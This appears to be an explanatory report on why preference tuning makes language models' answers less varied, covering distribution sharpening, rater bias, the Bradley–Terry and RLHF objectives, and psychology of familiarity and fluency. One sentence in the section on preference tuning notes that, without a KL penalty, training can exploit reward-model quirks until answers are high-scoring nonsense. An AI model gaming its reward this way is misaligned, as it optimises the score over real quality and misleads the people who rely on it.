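# Raters' preference for typical text and the sharpening of language models

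## What are sharpening and rater-bias transfer?

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Before a company releases a model as a chat assistant, it usually trains the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. This tuning makes the model's answers more useful but also more alike. Someone who asks a tuned model for a joke about coffee five times may get the same joke five times. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. In a post about the work, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all replying with an identical joke. In their illustration, the model before tuning produces several others, including one about a latte that goes to therapy.

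The varied "before" model in that illustration is hypothetical, but measurements point the same way. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reports that 917 of 1,008 jokes from an early version of ChatGPT were repeats or light rewordings of 25 jokes, though it gives no count for the untuned model. Zhang and colleagues compared poems written before and after tuning. They scored how much a model's poems differed in meaning, with 100% as the maximum, and found 45.4% for an untuned Llama model, 20.8% after the first stage of tuning and 10.8% after the next.

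Sharpening and rater-bias transfer are two explanations for why language models produce less varied text after tuning. In sharpening, tuning amplifies what the untuned model already favoured. In rater-bias transfer, the tuned model inherits the biases of the people who rated its answers. Both explanations depend on how tuning works.

### How preference tuning works

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. It builds an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) represents a base model as a distribution π_base(y | x), which gives the probability of every answer y for each prompt x. The logarithm of an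 answer's probability is its total log-likelihood, and dividing that by the number of tokens gives the average log-likelihood per token.

As a running example, suppose a base model can produce only four jokes about coffee, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Over many requests, it produces all four, and A appears four times as often as D.

Real base models make poor assistants because they continue a text where the user wanted a reply. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) notes that their output is varied, but much of it is low in quality or off topic. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) measured this tradeoff for one small model, Llama-3-8B. On open-ended prompts, the base version was 3.15 times more diverse, while the tuned version scored 5.95 times higher on quality,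 as judged by another language model. So some of the variety lost in tuning was probably unwanted. The coffee joke is harder to explain this way because the missing jokes were presumably fine.

Developers begin with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with suitable answers and train the base model to predict those answers, without anyone comparing one answer with another. This teaches the model to reply and what format to use. The datasets can contain millions of examples, although *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites work in which a thousand or fewer were enough.

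Comparison enters with preference optimization. Developers take two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. The rater is classically a person, but developers also use language models for the job: the training data for Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, include pairs that a GPT model judged, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

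Raters disagree with each other and with themselves, so developers need a way to get from scattered choices to a score. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of A beating B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to the reward of every coffee joke would not change any prediction. The formula also has no term for a rater's reasons. If raters choose A more often, r(A) goes up in the same way whether they do so because A is funnier, because it is longer, or because they have heard it before.

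Raters can judge only so many pairs. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, and they adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. It can then score answers that no rater has seen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the objective in its usual form, in which training looks for the model π with the largest value of

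E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the model's current answers. The second penalizes drift from a fixed starting point, the reference model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is the average, over answers drawn from the tuned model, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero if the model has not changed. The KL coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per unit of drift. Without the penalty, training can exploit quirks of the reward model until the answers are high-scoring nonsense, although some recent training recipes omit it by setting β to zero.

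Suppose the toy base model, with its four jokes, is also the reference model. A tuned model that told only joke A would have a divergence of log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. If β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.09 units of reward. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference that small means that raters choose one joke over the other 52 times in 100, so a slight edge in reward can be enough to outweigh the penalty for a drastic loss of variety.

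The reference model is often the base model in theory, but in practice it is typically the instruction-tuned model, as Yang and colleagues note. The instruction-tuned model has already lost some variety.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer compared with that of the rejected one, measuring both relative to the reference model. DPO was derived from the RLHF objective, but Yang and colleagues prove that the two match only if the reference model does not favor the rejected answers too strongly.

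### Distribution sharpening and mode collapse

Distribution sharpening means raising a model's probabilities to a power γ greater than 1, then dividing each result by their sum so that they add up to 1. Squaring the probabilities of jokes A to D (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.30, gives about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Joke A's probability rises, B's stays the same, and C's and D's fall. Higher powers shift even more probability to joke A.

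| Power γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Chance that two requests get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.90 |

The order of the jokes is the same in every row. Sharpening makes the most likely joke even more likely, and it can never put joke D on top. It also doesn't add any joke that the base model did not have.

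Sharpening, as this report uses the term, applies to whole answers. It is close to lowering a language model's temperature setting, which makes output more predictable. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each next token and rescales at every step. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) notes, drawing on earlier work, that this is not quite the same as squaring the probabilities of whole answers.

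"Sharpening" also has a broader meaning. Huang and colleagues, who gave an early formal treatment, use it for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is more certain of. Their simplest measure of certainty is total log-likelihood. They regard sharpening as beneficial, and for their problems it often is. On a set of mathematics questions, one small model's correct solutions had noticeably higher log-likelihoods than its wrong ones, so a shift towards likely answers was also a shift towards correct ones. Mittal and colleagues describe a stronger hypothesis that grew out of such results, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more confident in what it already preferred and adds little new. Their own mathematics experiments are evidence against the strong version, because rewards for correct answers produced larger and steadier gains than sharpening alone.

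Sharpening is harmful when a prompt has many good answers, as a request for a joke does, rather than one right answer, as a question in mathematics does. In the severe form of this harm, called mode collapse, a model gives only one or a few of the many good answers. (The mode of a distribution is its most probable value.) In the table, the model has more or less collapsed by the row for γ = 10. Mode collapse can also have causes other than sharpening. A model that told only joke D would have collapsed too, but sharpening could not have caused it, because D was the base model's least likely joke.

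### Rater-bias transfer

Rater-bias transfer occurs when a systematic error in raters' judgments carries over into the tuned model's behaviour. For example, suppose that raters compare many pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and choose the long one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this preference corresponds to a reward about 0.4 higher for the long answer. The reward model learns the preference and applies it to answers that no rater ever saw, so training makes long answers more likely everywhere and the tuned model becomes wordy. Zhang and colleagues mention length and style among the features that reward models can come to favour.

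This happens only when the error is systematic. If some raters prefer long answers and as many prefer short ones just as strongly, their errors roughly cancel in the scores. More data will not correct a bias that most raters share, because a larger sample only measures that bias more precisely.

This mechanism does not depend on what the base model found likely. Raters who like length would raise the probability of joke D if it were the longest of the four.

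### Rival explanations, and a claim that joins them

If tuned models repeat themselves because of sharpening, the sameness was already latent in the base model and came from the text it learned from and the way it learned. Rater bias would instead mean that the sameness came from people's judgments and entered during tuning.

Fortier and colleagues argue that the sameness comes from the base model. They fine-tuned a base Llama model on about a thousand examples, and in one experiment they included a single odd metaphor for each of several topics, such as comparing time to a sandwich. When they then asked for a metaphor about time, the model did not reproduce the sandwich, and 48% of its answers compared time to a river, a metaphor absent from the fine-tuning data. The model did learn an odd metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. They conclude that tuning can amplify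 sameness but has trouble introducing it, that more varied instruction data may not fix it, and that changes after pretraining may not be enough by themselves. Someone who blames the raters would instead work on the instructions given to raters, a wider range of raters, or reward models that correct for known biases.

Sharpening and rater-bias transfer can often explain the same observation. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, whereas the tuned models strongly favoured 7. People asked for a random number also favour 7, so the tuned models may have picked up a human bias. But 7 was also the base models' most frequent answer, by a much smaller margin, so tuning may instead have sharpened a preference they already had.

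Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2025 that, for one particular bias, the two accounts describe the same process. (Their paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, later appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It is named after a prompting method that asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities.) They claim that raters favour familiar, conventional text, for reasons that psychologists have long studied. A base model has learned what people usually write, so familiar text is also, roughly, the text to which it gives a high log-likelihood. This report calls that property typicality, and the tendency to rate the more typical of two equally good answers higher a typicality preference. Raters with this preference give extra reward to whatever the base model already found likely. Under the objective above, the best response to that extra reward is to raise the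 reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, provided that the base model is also the reference model. The raters' error would thus pass into the tuned model as sharpening.

If the claim holds, the repeated coffee joke is hard to attribute to either the base model or the raters alone, because the base model ranks the jokes and the raters push it further toward the ones it already ranks highly. But raters have other biases, such as a liking for long answers, which may not favor the text a base model is likely to produce. Models might also sharpen without any influence from raters. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a model that had gone through instruction tuning alone already repeated the same few jokes. It is therefore unclear whether a typicality preference removes the choice between sharpening and rater-bias transfer or turns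 it into a dispute about which of the raters' biases matter most.

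## Why might people rate familiar text higher?

For raters to push a model towards typical text in this way, familiar wording has to feel easier to read, and that ease has to make an answer seem better. This effect has to hold when paid raters compare two long answers. A language model's log-likelihood also has to be higher for text that people find more familiar. Psychologists have studied the link between ease and liking for decades, but mostly with pictures, faces and single words, and there is much less evidence on chatbot answers.

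### Repeated exposure

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people come to like things more simply by encountering them repeatedly, which is known as the mere-exposure effect. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) describes the usual experiment. Participants watch a slideshow in which, for example, two images appear nine times each, two appear three times each and two appear only once, and then rate how much they like them. More than 100 experiments have found higher ratings for the images that appeared more often.

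How much people come to like a repeated image depends on how often the other images in the slideshow appear. Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times and rated them on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times, 0.20 when they appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when they appeared 243 times. These separate experiments may have differed in other ways, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own, varying the absolute and relative number of exposures independently. Only the relative number significantly affected liking. Similarly, a 1989 meta-analysis by Robert Bornstein, which they cite, found a moderate effect of exposure when many items shared a presentation and no significant effect when each item was presented alone.

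Preference raters, like the participants in these experiments, compare one thing with another. More importantly, though, the participants had already seen the image they were rating, whereas a rater has usually seen neither answer before. A rater may already know the coffee joke about the mugging, but not a page of advice on a leaking boiler. At most, its phrases and general shape will be familiar. For familiarity to produce a preference for typical text, people's liking for things they have seen must therefore extend to new things that resemble them.

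In their review *Fluency shapes evaluations* (2025), Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo describe a preference for average or prototypical faces, birds, watches and other products. When a computer blends several faces into one, people who barely know the original faces generally prefer the blend, while people who know them well prefer the originals. What counts as typical therefore depends on what a person has seen, and two raters with different reading habits could disagree about which of two answers is more conventional.

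### Processing fluency

One explanation for the mere-exposure effect is that repeated exposure makes a thing easier to perceive, and people mistake the feeling of ease for liking. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. If this explanation is right, anything else that makes a thing easier to perceive should also make people like it more.

Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, tested this with three experiments that changed how easy the pictures were to see without repeating them. In the first, a brief image came before each picture, and participants judged the picture prettier if the image matched it. In the second, participants judged shapes prettier and less ugly when the contrast with the background was higher. If ease had merely led people to give higher numbers, the ugliness ratings should have gone up as well. In the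 third, participants liked pictures more when they stayed on the screen longer.

Similar effects occur with language. Winkielman and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred names that were easy to pronounce, including brand names and stock ticker symbols. In another study they cite, inconsistency lowered people's trust even when the researchers controlled for the message's content. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that ease feels good partly because it signals that the mind is working efficiently and partly because it signals familiar, predictable surroundings.

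People notice that a text is easy to read more readily than they notice why. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (2018), Schwarz describes readers who expected an exercise routine to be hard when its instructions were in a font that was hard to read. Similarly, a rater could find an answer easy to read because its phrasing is conventional, but attribute that ease to the quality of the advice.

The same confusion affects judgments of truth, which matters because developers often want raters to reward accuracy. Schwarz writes that people evaluate a claim by considering, among other things, whether it fits what they already know, whether it is internally consistent and whether other people accept it. They can work through the details or go by how easy the claim is to process. Familiar and coherent claims are usually easier to process, so this shortcut is often reasonable. But it also favours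 claims that are easy to process for irrelevant reasons, such as high contrast between the print and the page.

Zhang and colleagues also appeal to the availability heuristic, by which people judge how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. They add schema congruity, the fit between new information and the mental framework a person already has for the subject. Schwarz notes that material that agrees with a person's beliefs is also easier to process. If so, neither idea adds a separate explanation for why people prefer typical text.

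Rival explanations of the exposure effect do not all predict that raters will like conventional text. Zajonc thought that people are wary of new things and become less wary with repetition. That wariness would also count against an unusual answer. Mrkva and Van Boven argue instead that repetition makes items more salient, meaning that they stand out from the others, and that people like what stands out. In their statistical analyses, salience accounted for more of the effect than either fluency or reduced wariness. But a single new item among many familiar ones can also stand out, so if people like salient items, the one odd joke in a batch of stock jokes might benefit.

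### When ease does not raise ratings

Many classic experiments used very simple stimuli, such as geometric shapes and line drawings, and most of these were neutral or mildly pleasant. Albrecht and Carbon (2014), in *The Fluency Amplification Model*, therefore used 60 photographs of people, animals and objects, ranging from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Before each photograph, they flashed an outline for seven thousandths of a second. The outline came either from the same photograph, which made the photograph easier to recognise, or from a different one.

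On a six-point scale, people rated the easier version of the most pleasant photographs 5.08 and the harder version 4.99. For the most unpleasant photographs, they rated the easier version lower, at 1.60 compared with 1.68 for the harder one. Albrecht and Carbon concluded that ease might intensify people's existing reactions, not simply make them more positive. But in their second experiment, where the outline stayed on the screen for a tenth of a second, the effect on unpleasant photographs disappeared. The effect on the most pleasant ones remained, again at less than a tenth of a point.

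Effects of this size could still matter in training, because even a slight edge in reward can outweigh the penalty for lost variety. But a tenth of a point on a scale for photographs cannot be converted into a reward for text, so these experiments are better evidence that people prefer typical things than of how strong that preference is.

The preference for familiar things can also disappear when another difference affects how easy they are to process. In *Neurophysiological evidence that perceptions of fluency produce mere exposure effects*, Addante and Leynes (2016) showed people pictures of products, some of which they had seen earlier. When all the pictures in a block were equally clear, people preferred the products they had seen before. When clear and blurry pictures came in random order, people preferred the clear ones and no longer favoured the familiar products. Two chatbot answers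 may likewise differ in layout, length and organisation, all of which could affect how easy they are to read. Those differences might hide the effect of a smaller difference in how typical the wording is.

Schwarz explains that people treat a feeling, such as ease of reading, as information, and that they give it less weight once they attribute it to a source irrelevant to the question. A rater who thinks "this reads well only because I have seen it a hundred times" may therefore discount the ease.

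Sometimes people prefer difficulty. Winkielman and colleagues describe a study in which consumers judged products less valuable when the advertisement used an easy-to-read font, presumably because they took ease as a sign that the product was common. In other studies, people preferred unusual patterns to typical ones after researchers put them in an exploratory frame of mind or a good mood. A puzzle or a book can also disappoint by being too easy. Winkielman and colleagues conclude that the value of ease depends on a person's goals. Ease helps someone who wants a clear conclusion, but perhaps not someone who wants to be surprised.

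That distinction complicates the idea that raters prefer typical text. People who ask how to reset a password want a clear conclusion, and a conventional answer is probably a good one. People who ask for a joke or a poem are closer to wanting surprise. Lost variety does the most harm for requests like these, where the psychology also gives the least reason to expect raters to favour the familiar answer.

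### What carries over to a paid rater

Some features of the rater's job should strengthen the effect of ease. Schwarz notes that people respond more to changes in ease than to a constant level of it, so experiments find larger effects when each participant sees both easy and difficult material. Raters who compare two answers see this kind of contrast. People also rely more on a feeling when they lack the motivation or capacity to consider other information. A rater working quickly through long answers on an unfamiliar subject has little else to base a judgment on.

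Other features make the transfer less certain. The most direct experiments changed perceptual fluency, which is how easy something is to see or hear. Two answers on a rater's screen usually share a font and background, so any difference in ease must come mainly from their language and ideas. Psychologists call this kind of ease conceptual fluency, and it depends on how complex a message is, how well it fits its context and what the reader already knows. These influences are harder to separate from quality, because an answer that is needlessly complex or does not fit the question is worse.

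The question raters are asked could also matter. Winkielman and colleagues describe experiments with androgynous faces. Participants found the faces easy to process and liked them when they only had to detect whether a face was present. When they had to sort faces into male and female, they found the androgynous ones difficult and disliked them. By analogy, raters might favour a stock joke when asked which answer is more appropriate and reject it when asked which is more original, but none of these experiments tested that.

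A preference for typical text also requires that a feeling of ease can sway raters' judgments, and recent work suggests that many raters' judgments are unsettled enough for this. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They compared 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical material in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In 136 pairs, or about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help.

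Wording also affected ratings in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues paired prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to another.

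Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Preferences are unstable when neither answer is clearly better, and these are the cases that a preference for typical text concerns. But instability alone would not sharpen a model, because random choices roughly cancel out. The choices would have to lean consistently towards typical text. Ghafouri and colleagues found a consistent lean in harm scores, which were about 13 points lower on average from less consistent raters, but they did not test whether raters lean towards text that is easy to read.

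### Ratings of human and machine writing

If people like typical text, we might expect them to like text from language models, which is often formulaic. The best-known result of this kind comes from Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, which compared poems by ChatGPT with poems by famous poets. Participants rated the ChatGPT poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and were more likely to think that a person had written them.

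In the rating experiment, according to a Nature Asia press release, researchers divided 696 people into three groups and asked them to rate poems on 14 qualities. They told one group that people had written the poems, another that AI had, and the third nothing. The third group preferred the AI poems. The group told that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities, regardless of who had actually written them. People's beliefs about a text's origin can therefore counteract their liking for the text itself.

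Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier for non-experts to understand. This is the fluency explanation, but they offer it only as an interpretation and did not test it by varying the poems' difficulty. The study also did not control for the quality of the poems. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the AI poems in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If he is right, the readers preferred worse poems, so their bias does more than break ties between equally good ones. But if the readers judged well by their own standards, there may be no error to explain.

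Readers may like ChatGPT's poems because the model was tuned to produce text people like, rather than because the poems are typical. A better test of the typicality claim would compare ratings of texts to which a base model assigns higher and lower probability.

Experts' preferences are more mixed. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), Wang, Xing and colleagues asked ten researchers and students who work on language technology to choose among a human text and two machine texts, one from a prompt that asked for more human-like writing, or to reject all three. Across six datasets in Chinese, Russian and Arabic, the participants chose the human text about half the time. Where they had more trouble telling human from machine text, they chose a machine text at least two-thirds of the time.

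Wang and colleagues interpret this as an intuitive preference for machine text that appears when people cannot identify the source. The numbers are less striking than they look, because two of the three texts came from machines, so someone choosing at random would pick a machine text two-thirds of the time. The type of writing may also explain part of the difference, since the datasets with uncertain authorship consisted of summaries and tweets, while the easily identified ones were news, essays and answers to questions.

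The annotators valued human-written essays for their playfulness, sincerity and new ideas, and complained that the machine essays were shallow and left nothing to think about after the first reading. The machine essays were easy to follow, and the annotators counted this against them. On emotional questions, however, most annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some human replies were mean-spirited. This looks like a preference for kindness, which would raise the ratings of machine text whether or not it was typical.

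Few studies have directly tested whether people rate text higher when it is easier to read. One of them, *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, compared human and AI texts using readability scores, which estimate the age at which a person could read a text comfortably. The AI texts were harder to read, but the scores did not significantly correlate with participants' ratings of quality. The AI texts were an unusual sample, because they had gone through a service that writes at university level by default. The paper also suggests that participants may have paid more attention to the logic of the texts than to the style. If raters do the same, ease will influence them less than it influences people judging how pretty a shape is.

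### Does log-likelihood measure familiarity?

None of the studies above measured the log-likelihood of the texts. To connect them with sharpening, we need to know whether people find texts with a high likelihood under a language model familiar or easy.

The closest evidence comes from research on reading, where the usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of one-half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one-eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisals of all the tokens in an answer sum to its negative log-likelihood, so typical text has low surprisal.

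Before language models were good enough, researchers estimated how predictable a word was by asking people to guess it from the preceding words, a procedure called the cloze task. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) reproduces an example in which a large majority of people supply "glasses" after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", but hardly anyone does after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". In the dataset the example comes from, people guessed the right word about 91% of the time for sentences like the first and 1% for sentences like the second. If these proportions were the true probabilities, the surprisals would be about 0.1 and 6.6 bits. People generally read a word faster when it is more predictable.

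Nair and Oh tested whether a language model's surprisal or people's guesses better predicted reading times. They used GPT-2 small, an early and very small model, and six sets of measurements, some from eye-tracking and others from participants who pressed a key to reveal each word. They controlled for each word's length, frequency and position in the sentence. On four of the six measures, surprisal improved predictions that already used the guesses, but the guesses did not significantly improve predictions that already used surprisal. On the other two, neither predicted reading times very well.

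Brain recordings give a similar result. The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) reports that statistics from language use predicted the size of the N400 better than people's own judgments of how predictable the words were.

This is good evidence that log-likelihood is related to ease of reading. But Nair and Oh warn against concluding that the model predicts words as people do. Part of the model's advantage is that it assigns a separate probability to each unlikely word, while a researcher with fewer than 100 human guesses per sentence cannot distinguish a one-in-a-thousand word from a one-in-a-million word. The model was also trained on far more text than anyone could read, and it has perfect access to every preceding word.

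As models grow, this extra knowledge makes them worse at predicting reading times. Oh and Schuler reported the pattern in 2023, and also found that the fit was best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny amount by current standards. Later work by Oh and colleagues attributed the problem to word frequency. A large model may have read enough to expect a rare name or technical term that still slows a human reader down. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, review these findings. (Their abstract states that larger models predict reading times better, but the body of the paper and the studies it cites have it the other way round.)

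Jacobs and Grobol compared language models' predictions with people's guesses for 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", with at least 100 responses to each. They used models from the Pythia family, which range from very small to moderately small and were all trained on the same text. The larger models generally ranked people's answers more accurately. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that guessing a word depends more on the meaning of the sentence, which larger models capture better, while reading speed depends more on local patterns of words.

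Even the best of these models only roughly predicted what people would say. Its probabilities had a correlation of about 0.49 with the human ones. It also underestimated common answers, giving a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three-quarters of people had supplied. Jacobs and Grobol did not test models as large as those companies now use, so it is unclear how much better the fit would be with larger models.

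Log-likelihood can reflect more than one kind of familiarity. A small model may better predict how quickly people will read a text, while a larger one may better predict which words they expect next. A rater's sense that an answer is familiar could involve both, along with recognition of clichés and stock formats, which neither reading times nor next-word guesses capture. Reading speed also differs from a feeling of ease. Winkielman and colleagues point out that people can process something quickly without noticing that it was easy, although they add that unnoticed ease may still influence judgment.

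Length creates another mismatch between fluency and distribution sharpening. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with a surprisal of 2 bits each and another has 100 tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit each. The longer answer is more predictable per token, so it should be easier to read. But its total surprisal is 100 bits, compared with 20 for the shorter one, so the model assigns it a far lower probability. The average log-likelihood per token is therefore closer to what psychologists mean by fluency, whereas sharpening acts on the total. Unless the answers are about the same length, raters who like easy reading may not prefer the ones that sharpening makes more likely.

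Log-likelihood may be only a rough measure of familiarity, so raters could prefer familiar text even if their ratings are only weakly related to log-likelihood. A strong relationship could also arise without any bias towards familiar text, because flaws such as spelling mistakes make a text both less likely and worse. A typicality preference therefore has to be defined with quality held fixed. If raters do give higher scores to likelier answers of equal quality, the effect on training will be the same whether the reason is ease of reading, wariness of the new or something else.

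## How does a preference for typical text sharpen the tuned model?

Zhang and colleagues derive the sharpening by adding a typicality preference to the reward and finding the model that does best under the usual training objective. Their algebra is correct, but they treat the base model and the reference model as the same. The amount of sharpening also depends on whether raters respond to an answer's total log-likelihood or its average per token.

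### Adding typicality to the reward

In their model, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term, r_true, is the answer's true quality. The second is the typicality preference. Its weight, α, is the reward that raters add for each unit of log-likelihood, regardless of the answer's quality. The last term is noise, which can differ between prompts but is the same for every answer to one prompt.

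The four coffee jokes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under the reference model. If they are equally funny, their rewards differ only in the typicality term. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so this term lowers the reward, but by less for likelier jokes. If α is 0.1, the term is 0.1 × log(0.4), or about −0.09, for joke A and 0.1 × log(0.1), or about −0.23, for joke D, so A's reward is 0.14 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters with this bias would choose A over D between 53 and 54 times in 100, and few of them would notice the bias.

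### The model that training looks for

Preference optimization looks for the model π with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty. For a single prompt, this means maximizing the average, over the answers the model gives, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

To find the maximum, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

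β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the rewards and the reference model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is π*.

The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Gans (2026) describes RLHF as this kind of exponential tilting in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* and argues that it can amplify errors when the learned reward differs from true quality. Raters' preference for typical text is one such error.

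### Where the power comes from

With the biased reward in place of r, the factor e^(r/β) splits into three. The noise contributes e^(ε(x)/β), which is the same for every answer to the prompt and cancels when we divide by Z. Quality contributes e^(r_true/β). The typicality term contributes e^((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. The formula for π* already contains π_ref once, so the powers add:

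π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. Among answers of equal quality, the quality factor is the same and also cancels, so only the power of π_ref remains, which is distribution sharpening.

For the four jokes, let β also be 0.1, so that α equals β and γ is 2. The tuned model then tells the jokes with the squared and rescaled probabilities, about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Joke A was four times as likely as joke D before tuning and is now 16 times as likely, although the raters favoured it only slightly. Their slight preference has a large effect because dividing by a β of 0.1 multiplies every difference in reward by ten before it enters the exponential.

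Zhang and colleagues call the typicality preference a tie-breaker. They apply the argument to sensible answers of equal true quality, since a well-trained model would rarely produce nonsensical ones. They add that the answers need only be roughly equal in quality. In the joke example, suppose D is in fact the funniest. If raters had no typicality preference, D would need a lead in quality of about 0.14 for the tuned model to tell it as often as A. With α at 0.1, it would need a lead of 0.28, enough for unbiased raters to prefer it about 57 times in 100. In general, the typicality preference makes the required lead γ times as large. A clearly better joke can still win, and the preference for typical text matters mostly when jokes are close in quality.

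### What the formula implies

If α is zero and the answers are equally good, γ is 1 and the best model is the reference model. The tuned model would tell all four jokes as often as before. Perfect preference optimization therefore does not by itself remove variety among equally good answers. It sharpens them only if the reward rises with log π_ref.

Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this sharpening. Zhang and colleagues stress that the bias is in the preference data, so a reward model that predicts raters' choices more accurately also reproduces their preference for typical text more accurately.

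A negative α would have the opposite effect. If raters preferred unusual jokes just as strongly, so that α was −0.1 and β was 0.1, then γ would be zero and the tuned model would tell each of the four jokes a quarter of the time. If that preference were even stronger, joke D would become the most common. Psychological research includes cases where people prefer novelty, so α could be negative in practice.

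The formula uses a single α for all prompts. If raters like conventional wording in instructions for resetting a password but not in jokes, α should be positive for the instructions and near zero for the jokes, and tuning with an ideal reward model would sharpen only the instructions. A real reward model learns from both kinds of prompt, so it could learn to reward conventional wording from the instructions and then reward it in jokes too.

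Only the ratio of α to β matters, so a weak bias can sharpen the model as much as a strong one if the KL penalty is also weak. If developers omit the penalty, the formula for γ divides by zero, and the optimal model puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. If the four jokes are equally funny, any positive α then gives joke A the highest reward, and the optimal model tells only that joke.

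### Sharpening as a reward

Researchers who study sharpening reach the same equation without any raters. Huang and colleagues ask how a model could improve with no outside feedback, and their proposal is that the model can score its own answers. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is log π_base(y | x) and nothing else. With a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model, the optimum is

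π_base · e^((1/β) log π_base) = π_base^(1 + 1/β), before dividing by the sum

This is the formula for biased raters with α equal to 1 and no differences in quality.

Mittal and colleagues define distribution sharpening by reinforcement learning with the same reward but set β to zero, so that the target is the base model's single most likely answer. They also study a target that combines sharpening with a reward r_task for doing the task well:

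π* ∝ π_base^γ · e^(r_task/β)

This has the same form as the result for biased raters, except that the researchers choose the exponent themselves by using an already sharpened version of the base model as the reference model. They call the exponent α, but it corresponds to γ here, not to the typicality weight.

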